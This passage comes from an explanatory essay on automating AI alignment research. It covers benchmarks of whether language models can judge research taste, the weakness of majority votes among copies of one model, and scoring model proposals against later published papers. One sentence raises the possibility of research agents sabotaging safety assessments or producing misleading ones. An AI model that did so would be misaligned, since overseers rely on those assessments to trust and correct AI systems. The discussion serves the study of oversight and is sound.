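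Pfau also co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which warns that automated research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it.

A language model could judge the agent's choices, but current models are poor at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling their scores, and the benchmark kept only judgements in which they reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60%.

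With 92 pairs, 60% is about 55 correct choices. Guessing would give 46 on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 5, so this result is not clearly better than chance.

The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would teach them more. A commenter on *TASTE* also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A low score is still a problem for anyone who wants to use these models to reward taste, because the reward wouldn't follow the experts' preferences or any other known standard.

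More judges would help only if they made different mistakes. If 25 judges were each right 60% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 85% of the time. Copies of one model would make mostly the same mistakes, so their majority vote might be little better than a single judgement. Pfau considers this a general weakness of automated research. Human scientists correct many errors because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. A field that relies on a few closely related models could make the same mistakes throughout.

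Later events provide a test that needs no judge. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with papers that human researchers published in the same fields in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, the models chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches.

To check whether the proposals that matched no human paper were good ideas the field had overlooked, experts reviewed AI proposals and real papers without knowing which were which. They rated the AI proposals lower, especially on their chances of success, and rated the unmatched ones lowest. Most of the unmatched proposals were therefore probably unusual because they were weaker.

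The answers to this test do not exist when the models write their proposals, so no agent can look them up. As a reward, though, the score would take a year to arrive and would favour proposals for work the field was about to do anyway. An agent trained on it would learn to predict trends in interpretability research, and would earn nothing for a good question that everyone else had missed.
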